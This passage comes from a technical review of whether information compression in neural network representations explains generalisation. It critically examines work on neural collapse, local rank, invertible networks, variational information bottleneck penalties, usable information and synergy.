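where V is the average within-class variance over the whole data distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With V = 0.0002 and σ = 0.01, the limit is 1 nat. Halving σ raises it to 4 nats with no change in the network's clusters, so the theorem limits information only relative to the chosen noise.

Sakamoto and Sato also prove, for a certain type of network with weight decay, that clustering can lag far behind fitting. The time to fit the training data does not depend on the strength of the weight decay, but the time for the classes to collapse is inversely proportional to it. They tested this on MNIST with unusually large starting weights, which produced grokking (delayed generalisation). The within-class variance on the training set fell when test accuracy rose, and stronger weight decay made both happen earlier.

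Estimates of the superfluous information changed in a similar way, though with strong weight decay they fell slightly later than the variance. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for mutual information, so they are better evidence of a trend than of its size.

### When the two measures disagree

Adilova and colleagues use a toy model to separate two causes of low superfluous information. The encoder places each input near the centre of its class and then adds noise. The *spread variance* describes how far the inputs of a class lie from its centre before the noise, and the *noise variance* describes the noise itself. In two dimensions,

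I(X;T|Y) = log₂(1 + spread variance/noise variance) bits.

The information depends on the ratio of the two variances, while the width of the clusters depends on their sum.

| Spread variance | Noise variance | Sum | I(X;T\|Y) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 6.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.101 | 0.01 |

Dividing the variances of the spread and the noise by 100 tightens the clusters but leaves the information at 1 bit. If the spread is large and the noise is small, swapping their variances keeps the clusters equally wide but removes nearly all the superfluous information.

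Adilova and colleagues then compared about 500 trained networks across eight combinations of architecture and dataset, using data that included images and news text. In four combinations, the training objective penalised I(X;T|Y), and the network learned how much noise to add to T. In the other four, the network multiplied its activations by random noise, a continuous form of dropout, and a separate penalty encouraged or discouraged clustering. They proved that I(X;T) is finite with this kind of dropout and used a pair of neural networks to estimate I(X;T).

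In both groups, networks with less information tended to have looser clusters. The rank correlation between information and NC on the training data was −0.75 with the information penalty and −0.46 with dropout. Goldfeld and colleagues found the opposite pattern, and the toy model suggests why. They kept the noise fixed while the encoder changed, so tighter clusters meant less information. A network trained with an information penalty can instead reduce the penalty by adding noise, which lowers the information and widens the clusters. This explains the dropout results less well, because the dropout noise had a fixed size relative to the activations.

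The correlation between information and NC also changed sign across three dropout configurations. It was −0.54 in the one that underfitted, 0.27 in the one that trained normally and 0.37 in the one that overfitted. Adilova and colleagues conjecture that how well a network generalises affects both measures. But the configurations also differed in dataset or training settings, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of generalisation.

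With the information penalty, networks that kept *more* information were more accurate on test data (a rank correlation of 0.74), as were networks with tighter clusters (−0.88 with NC). Underfitting probably explains much of both correlations, since the strongest penalties left networks unable to learn the task. With dropout, neither measure predicted the gap between training and test accuracy (correlations of 0.13 for information and 0.02 for NC, averaged over random seeds).

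### Rank during training

Patel and Shwartz Ziv measured local rank in fully connected networks with 200 neurons per hidden layer, trained on artificial Gaussian data and on MNIST. Local rank dropped in every layer late in training on both datasets. They also proved that, under certain conditions, the network with the smallest weights that still fits the training data by a fixed margin must have at least one layer of limited local rank. For very deep networks, the limit approaches 2‖W‖²/ε², where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. With ‖W‖ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 200, which does not restrict a layer of 200 neurons.

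The connection to mutual information is well established only for Gaussian data. If X and Y are jointly Gaussian, the best encoder for the information bottleneck objective is a linear map with added noise, and its rank rises in steps as β increases. Patel and Shwartz Ziv saw such a step in networks trained with a bottleneck penalty on five-dimensional Gaussian data. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, local rank also rose with β, but accuracy fell, which is puzzling because a higher β in their objective gives more weight to information about the label. They leave the general relationship between rank and information as an open question.

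Later work connects local rank to the shape of the function a network computes. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, show that networks with low-dimensional representations have fewer boundaries between regions near the data. The density of these boundaries limits how much the output varies over the data, which may help explain resistance to small, deliberately harmful changes to the input.

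A network can also respond more weakly to an input direction without ignoring it. *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural networks* analyses data whose labels vary along only some input directions. When a network with one hidden layer starts from tiny weights, its first layer becomes less sensitive to the other directions by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of training examples. This compression does not occur when the starting weights are large.

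*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) reports a similar concentration in language models. It measures how a model's final layer responds to small changes at its first layer, and summarises that response by its *effective rank*, a count of directions that gives strong ones more weight than weak ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank was about 7 out of a possible 4,096. In OLMo, it fell from about 326 before training to about 42 after 1.41 million steps. Weak responses can remain even when the effective rank is low. If one direction accounts for 99% of the squared response and another for 1%, the effective rank is 1.06, but an exact reading of the activity could recover both.

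### What the worst-case argument needs

In the 2015 argument, the error bound grows with K, the number of distinct values a representation takes, and 2^I(X;T) is substituted for K. The argument therefore needs information compression, and strictly speaking a small K. Moving the values closer together does not help, since the tightly clustered neuron in the eight-input table still has K = 8 and I(X;T) = 3 bits. The clustering that Goldfeld and colleagues found therefore does not establish the compression that the argument needs.

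Clustering can make a counting bound useful if the decoder treats nearby activations alike. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most 10 times any change in T. In the tightly clustered neuron, every value lies within 0.006 of its class mean, so replacing each value with that mean changes the loss by at most 0.06 and leaves only two distinct values (K = 2). By the rounding argument of Kawaguchi and colleagues, the gap for the original network is at most the bound for K = 2 plus 0.12. With the wider interval, the same replacement could change the loss by as much as 1, and the bound would be vacuous.

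Clustering also gives a direct limit on error that doesn't involve mutual information. For two classes, Sakamoto and Sato's theorem implies that the error rate for each class is at most

1/(1 + m²/V),

where m is the distance from the class mean to the decision boundary, provided that the mean is on the correct side. If m = 0.5 and V = 0.01, the limit is 3.8%. But m and V describe the whole data distribution, and tight clusters on the training set do not guarantee tight clusters elsewhere. The memorising encoder from earlier has an NC of zero on its training data and still mislabels half of all new inputs. Sakamoto and Sato bound the difference between the training and true variances, but their bound depends on the size of the network's weights, so clustering alone does not provide the guarantee.

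Low rank has a role in another type of bound. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a result that, without constants and logarithmic factors, takes the form

gap ≲ √( (1/n) Σ (dₗ + dₗ₋₁) rₗ₋₁ ).

The sum runs over layers, dₗ is the width of layer l, and rₗ₋₁ is roughly the number of directions the previous layer's activations occupy across the dataset. This differs from local rank, which counts directions in the input. For three layers with widths of 200 throughout and 60,000 examples, the expression is 2, which is vacuous, if the activations use all 200 directions, and 0.45 if they use only 10. In Li and Xu's experiments, these ranks fell during training, and the bound often shrank as networks grew.

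The bound applies to learned representations and contains no I(X;T), so it does not require a layer to make any two inputs indistinguishable. The version Li and Xu prove without extra conditions uses activations on the whole data distribution as well as the training set. Computing the ranks from the training set alone requires a further condition, and they do not establish when trained networks satisfy it.

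## Whether compression causes better generalisation

A test of whether compression causes better generalisation has to change I(X;T) while holding everything else fixed, though it isn't obvious what that includes. The generalisation gap depends only on the data and the function from inputs to predictions, so once training has settled that function, changing the network's internal representations without changing the function can't affect the gap. If compression matters, it must act during training, by leading the network to functions that generalise better. A convincing experiment would therefore manipulate I(X;T) during training and rule out other causes of a change in the gap, such as smaller weights, added noise or a looser fit to the training data.

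### Changing the information but not the function

The two-weight linear network that Saxe and colleagues used to criticise noise-based measurements also works as a small causal experiment. Rescaling its weights moved the measured I(X;T) from 3.3 bits to 0.007 bits without changing any predictions. That change appears only because noise is assumed, but the eight-input example shows the same thing with exact values. The network that copies its input keeps 3 bits in its hidden layer, while the one whose hidden layer only sorts inputs into low and high keeps 1 bit. The two networks make identical predictions, so they have the same generalisation gap.

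Saxe and colleagues also studied larger linear networks, in which they could calculate both the error and the information. A "teacher" network generates data by multiplying 100 random inputs by fixed weights W₀ and adding noise. A "student" with 100 hidden neurons and weight matrices W₁ and W₂ learns from these examples. Up to a scaling factor on the first term, its error on new data is

‖W₀ − W₂W₁‖² + noise variance.

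The error depends on the product W₂W₁, whereas I(X;T) in the hidden layer depends only on W₁ and the assumed noise.

Saxe and colleagues trained two linear student networks, neither of which compressed at any point in training. One generalised well, while the other overfitted badly and its hidden layer lost information about the label as it did so. They attribute the difference to the amount of data, since linear networks overfit most when there are as many examples as inputs. (The paper gives 100 examples for both students, so one of those numbers is probably a misprint.) They also trained a tanh network on 30% of the data for the twelve-input task. It compressed substantially and still overfitted modestly, much as the 2017 network had when trained on 5% of the patterns.

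| | Generalised well | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | Tanh network, original training set | Tanh network, 30% of the data |
| Did not compress | ReLU network; first linear student | Second linear student |

Networks can compress with or without generalising well, and generalise well with or without compressing, so measured compression is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. It could still be a cause, just as smoking causes lung cancer although many smokers never develop it and some non-smokers do. Saxe and colleagues found "no evident causal connection", which is weaker than showing that there is none. Their linear tasks were also unusual because every input varied by the same amount. In real tasks the inputs that vary most may also be the most relevant, and the study did not investigate that case.

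### Image classifiers that discard nothing

The linear and eight-input networks are toys, and one might suspect that a hard task leaves no choice but to discard information. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, tested this on ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes of photographs. They built a network whose hidden layers cannot lose anything. Leaving out a reshuffling step, each block splits its activity into two halves, a and b, and computes

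a′ = b and b′ = a + F(b),

where F is an ordinary stack of convolutions and ReLUs. To run the block backwards, set b = a′ and a = b′ − F(a′). F itself need not be invertible, because the reverse calculation only has to compute F again. If a = 3, b = 5 and F squares its input, the block outputs 5 and 28, and subtracting 5² from 28 recovers the 3. Most image networks reduce resolution by throwing values away. i-RevNet moves neighbouring pixels into separate channels, which an exact inverse can undo.

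Jacobsen and colleagues compared two versions with a standard ResNet and with RevNet, the partly reversible design on which they built.

| Network | Hidden layers invertible | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | No | 26 | 75.3 |
| RevNet | No | 28 | 74.8 |
| i-RevNet, widened | Yes | 181 | 75.3 |
| i-RevNet, similar size | Yes | 29 | 73.3 |

The widened version matched ResNet, but with about seven times as many parameters. The version of similar size was 1.5 points behind RevNet, a gap that Jacobsen and colleagues attributed to narrower early layers and limited tuning. This version's training loss fell much as ResNet's did, so its lower accuracy could reflect a slightly larger generalisation gap. But it had 300 layers to ResNet's 50, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of discarding information.

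i-RevNet does compress its input at the very end. After the last invertible layer, it averages each channel over the image, applies a ReLU and projects the result onto the 1,000 classes, so the predicted class carries at most 10 bits about the photograph. This compression cannot explain why some networks generalise, because the same limit applies to an untrained classifier or one that has memorised its training set. Using it to defend the 2015 argument also gives up the original conclusion, which was about hidden layers.

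A better reply is that a little noise or coarse binning would erase much of the detail the network preserves. Jacobsen and colleagues found that small changes to the representation can cause large changes in the reconstructed image, so much of the detail survives only as tiny differences in activity. They also found that successive layers draw images of the same class together and separate the classes, and they offer this contraction as an alternative explanation for the network's success. It is a form of the geometric compression described in the previous section and does not require losing information.

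"Must compress" can therefore mean several things, and the evidence does not count against all of them.

| Possible meaning | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Hidden layers must discard information about the input | i-RevNet, whose hidden layers keep all of it |
| Measured I(X;T) must fall during training | The ReLU network and the first linear student |
| Lower I(X;T) must mean a smaller gap | The rescaled linear network, and the tanh network that compressed and overfitted |
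| The prediction must carry less information than the input | None, but this holds for any image classifier |
| Activity for inputs of the same class must draw together | None from these experiments |

Discarding information could still help generalisation without being necessary for it. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (Qi, 2026) derives bounds on generalisation error that depend on the information lost through irreversible operations, the largest possible loss, and a conditional entropy relating features to labels. This possible benefit of irreversible layers does not conflict with i-RevNet, because a network can do better than its bound.

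### Synthetic tasks with computable entropies

Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, looked for a link between compression and generalisation in nonlinear networks with hundreds of neurons per layer. They used the replica formula, a tool from statistical physics that gives the entropy of a wide layer if its weight matrices are sufficiently random. Because ordinary training would destroy that randomness, they wrote each weight matrix as a rotation, a stretch and a second rotation, and trained only the stretch. They proved the formula for certain two-layer networks with random weights and checked it against exact values while training linear networks. As in other work on deterministic networks, they assumed a little noise only for the measurement.

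A linear student with 1,500 inputs gained information about its input throughout training, yet its final losses on training and test data were almost equal (0.00474 and 0.00479). For the nonlinear networks, Gabrié and colleagues generated 500 correlated inputs from 100 hidden numbers and used the sign of the first number as the label, so the other 99 were irrelevant. I(X;T) fell in every hidden layer, after at most an early rise, both with ReLU and with hardtanh, a version of tanh made of straight lines. Test accuracy was 99.1% with ReLU and 99.6% with hardtanh.

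In the hardtanh network, two layers showed no compression for an initial period. Test accuracy did not lag behind training accuracy during this period, as it might have if compression drove generalisation. Compression was also no stronger in deeper layers. Gabrié and colleagues conclude that the link between compression and generalisation "remains elusive".

These experiments were unlikely to show a link between compression and the generalisation gap. The training sets typically held a few hundred times as many examples as there were inputs, and with so much data the gap was close to zero whether or not a network compressed. Testing what reduces the gap requires a task where the gap is large enough for a reduction to be measurable.

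### Penalising information during training

A more direct approach is to add a penalty on I(X;T) to the training objective. The best-known method comes from *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016). Its encoder turns each input into a normal distribution, with a mean and a variance for every neuron, and the network draws T at random from that distribution. The penalty is the KL divergence from a fixed reference distribution r, usually the standard normal. Averaged over inputs, it equals

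I(X;T) + KL(p ‖ r),

where p is the overall distribution of T. The second term is never negative, so the penalty is an upper limit on I(X;T).

A network can reduce this penalty by adding noise or by moving an input's activity closer to that of other inputs. For a single neuron with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the penalty is 3.8 nats. Raising the standard deviation to 1 reduces it to 2.0 nats, while halving the mean instead reduces it to 2.3 nats.

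With a well-chosen penalty on MNIST, the network kept about 10 bits of information about each image, which was enough to classify the digits well. Weaker penalties raised I(X;T), which improved performance on the training set but could lead to overfitting. Too strong a penalty sharply increased the error rate. These results are consistent with compression reducing overfitting up to a point. But the penalty changes the noise in the network as well as I(X;T), so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

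Much of the reported benefit is in resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* reports a significant improvement in this resistance. In *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning*, Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2024) derive a tighter version of the bound and also emphasise robustness to such attacks. This robustness is useful, but the generalisation gap concerns new, unaltered inputs.

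### A penalty on concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people can understand, such as a bird's wing colour, and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) treated the concept layer as T and penalised I(X;T). They tried two forms of the penalty on several types of model. The table gives the change in class accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the same model without the penalty.

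| Dataset | Comparisons | Worst change | Best change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 14 | +0.4 | +4.7 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 14 | −1.3 | +0.3 |
| aPY (objects) | 10 | −0.2 | +6.3 |

Accuracy on AwA2 fell in half of the comparisons, although Galliamov and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. On aPY, the two weakest models, which started below 80%, gained the most. These are changes in test accuracy, and the comparison does not show whether the gains come from a smaller generalisation gap or a better fit to the training data.

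Compression probably does not explain all of these gains. Adding the penalty lowered I(X;T) as intended in one type of model, but in the standard concept bottleneck models, the networks trained *without* the penalty had compressed more. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that those networks "over-compress" and lose features they need. If so, the penalised models did better while keeping more information about the input, so a fall in I(X;T) cannot explain their improvement. The researchers also tried six penalty strengths on one model. If compression caused the gains, the gains should normally vary with the strength, but the results were inconclusive.

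The penalty reduced *concept leakage*, the extra information about the image that ends up in the concept layer. On CUB, one leakage score fell from 4.69 to about 2.0 in a standard model. The penalty may therefore have improved the kind of information the layer kept, even where it did not reduce the amount.

### Noise or compression

Amjad and Geiger argue that gains of this sort come from departures from the information bottleneck principle, not from the principle itself. SGD cannot minimise the original objective in a deterministic network, so the successful methods must have changed something, for example by adding noise or replacing mutual information with a better-behaved quantity. In their view, these changes help because they encourage representations that withstand small disturbances and allow simple decision rules. They suggest that designing penalties for those properties directly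 may be better.

The argument is strong for deterministic networks, but a noisy network has a finite I(X;T), and reducing it could itself affect generalisation. Training a network with the noise but without the penalty is one way to check. Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020) made this comparison on CIFAR-10 in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*. They trained an encoder, froze it, then trained a new classifier on its output. The table gives the classifier's log loss on test data, where lower is better and giving all ten classes equal probability would score 2.3. For the worst case, they deliberately trained the classifier to do well on the training set and badly on the test set.

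| How they trained the encoder | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 4.62 | 10.23 |
| Weight decay | 4.96 | 10.25 |
| Noise only | 4.34 | 8.61 |
| Variational penalty on I(X;T) | 1.76 | 1.82 |
| Dropout | 1.49 | 1.90 |
| Penalty on usable information | 1.38 | 1.41 |

Adding noise alone barely helped, while the variational penalty cut the average loss by more than half. This counts against the idea that noise alone produces the gains, but it is not conclusive, because an encoder without a penalty may learn to keep its noise too small to matter. Dropout, which has no explicit information term, did better on average than the variational penalty. The setting was also artificial, since Dubois and colleagues avoided other sources of regularisation, such as large learning rates.

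A penalty can also lower I(X;T) without improving generalisation. In Kawaguchi and colleagues' toy experiment, explicitly penalising information removed the correlation between I(X;T) and the generalisation gap. Explicit penalties can improve generalisation in some settings, but none of these experiments shows that the fall in I(X;T) causes the improvement.

### Counting only the information a classifier can use

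The last row of the table refers to Dubois and colleagues' own proposal. Mutual information counts everything that any decoder could extract, however complicated the decoder. They count only what a chosen family V of classifiers can use, a quantity known as V-information:

I_V(T→Y) = H(Y) − (lowest expected log loss of any classifier in V).

In the earlier example, a layer outputs 1 or 3 for one class and 2 or 4 for the other, with all four values equally likely. The output carries 1 bit about the label, but a classifier that can place only one threshold can use at most 0.31 bits.

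They measure compression in a similar way, by giving the examples within each class arbitrary labels and testing how well a classifier in V can predict those labels from T. If none can do better than chance, no classifier in V can distinguish two examples of the same class. The tightly clustered neuron from the previous section keeps all 3 bits about its input, but a classifier whose output changes only gradually with T can use almost none of the detail within a class. When V contains every possible classifier, the ideal representation is the original minimal sufficient one.

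Dubois and colleagues prove a theorem for tasks in which each input has exactly one correct label. Suppose a representation gives classifiers in a family V as much usable information about the label as possible, and no usable information for distinguishing inputs with the same label. Then every classifier in V that minimises the training loss also achieves the best possible expected loss on new data, because it must treat a new example as it treats the training examples of the same class.

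The theorem concerns the true data distribution, which a learner does not know. On the training set alone, the memorising encoder looks perfect, because its output is the label. Dubois and colleagues bound the error from estimating their objective on a sample. But the bound gives no assurance about compression, because one of its terms is as large as the compression part of the objective can be and does not shrink with more data.

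Their experiments are more persuasive. To apply the penalty, they train extra classifiers to predict arbitrary labels within each class, and train the encoder to make those classifiers fail. On CIFAR-10, strengthening the penalty steadily reduced both the usable information within classes and the gap between training and test performance. Beyond a certain strength, the encoder also lost label information and test performance fell. When they overlaid MNIST digits on the photographs as a distraction, stronger penalties made the digits harder to recover from T.

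This is close to the experiment described at the start of the section, and Dubois and colleagues say it suggests a causal relationship. But the quantity they changed is closely tied to overfitting by construction. A classifier overfits by treating training examples differently from other examples of the same class, and the penalty trains the encoder to prevent this.

They also trained convolutional networks with various settings and kept the 562 that reached a training loss of 0.01. This is an advantage over Kawaguchi and colleagues' test of 540 networks, where differences in training loss could explain much of the correlation. Usable information within classes had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.50 with the gap in log loss and 0.47 with the gap in accuracy. The path norm had correlations of 0.36 and 0.35, and a measure of how sharply the loss rises when the weights change had correlations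 of 0.23 and 0.39. They did not include I(X;T) in the comparison, so it does not show how much the new definition improves on the old one.

In the penalty experiments, defining usable information by a larger family than the classifier's own raised the average loss from 1.38 to 1.74. The larger family brings the definition closer to ordinary mutual information, and Dubois and colleagues conclude that the original form of compression is undesirable in practice. However, the larger family may simply have been harder to train against.

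Dubois and colleagues' theory replaces the 2015 argument rather than repairing it, because it drops the claim that hidden layers must hold few bits about the input. They cite invertible networks as evidence against that claim. Their theory still keeps the intuition that a good representation hides differences between examples with the same label.

### Synergy between inputs

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, stay closer to the original picture of fitting followed by compression, but change the quantity that has to fall. They start from *synergy*, the information that inputs provide only in combination. Suppose the label records whether two random bits differ. Neither bit alone reveals anything about the label, but together they determine it. For N inputs, Westphal and colleagues define synergy as

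I(X;Y) − (1/N) Σ [ I(X₋ᵢ;Y) + I(Xᵢ;Y) ],

where Xᵢ is one input and X₋ᵢ is all the others. In the two-bit example the synergy is 1 bit. If the label merely copied the first bit, it would be 0.

The complexity term in their theory is half the average that this formula subtracts, with Y replaced by a variable Q. Q combines the network's predictions with the correct labels and emphasises pairs that occur together more often than by chance. When the complexity term is low, neither single inputs nor the remaining inputs reveal much about Q on their own.

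This term does fall in ReLU networks. Westphal and colleagues repeated the twelve-input experiment with five activation functions. Using binning, they found a compression phase in the new term with all five, but in the final layer's I(X;T) only with tanh. A kernel density estimator also gave compression with all five. With a third estimator, which assumes normal distributions, the new term often fell and then rose again.

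The result is less certain for large networks. In ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, which use ReLU, the term fell when estimated by binning, but the other two estimators gave no interpretable pattern. To bin the data, Westphal and colleagues reduced each of 5,000 images to 50 numbers and divided each number into 30 bins. This allows so many possible patterns that nearly every image probably had its own, even with one number left out. In that case the estimate of I(X₋ᵢ;Q) equals the entropy of Q, and its fall may show only that the network's outputs became less varied.

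Westphal and colleagues' theoretical case for synergy assumes part of what is in dispute. They compare two functions that carry the same total information about the input and some independent noise. The more synergistic function carries less information about the input and the noise taken separately. To conclude that it generalises better, they rely on earlier claims that low information about the input helps generalisation.

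They also report a correlation of −0.79 between synergy and the generalisation gap in ResNets of eight depths. For this test they measured synergy between an image and the random crops and flips used in training, not between the parts of an image. To estimate it, they trained a second network to predict the first one's outputs from unaltered images, then divided its remaining loss by the total entropy. That loss includes the first network's uncertainty, so a shallow network that fits its training data loosely would have high measured synergy and a small generalisation gap even if crops and flips didn't affect its predictions.

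The new complexity term depends only on the inputs, predictions and labels. Networks that compute the same function therefore get the same value, so the objection from Saxe and colleagues' rescaled network no longer applies. But the term no longer includes T, so it implies nothing about what hidden layers must discard. Once a network predicts every training label correctly, its predictions Q equal the labels Y, and the term depends only on the task. A network that has memorised its training set then has the same complexity on that set as one that has learned the true rule, even though only the second generalises.
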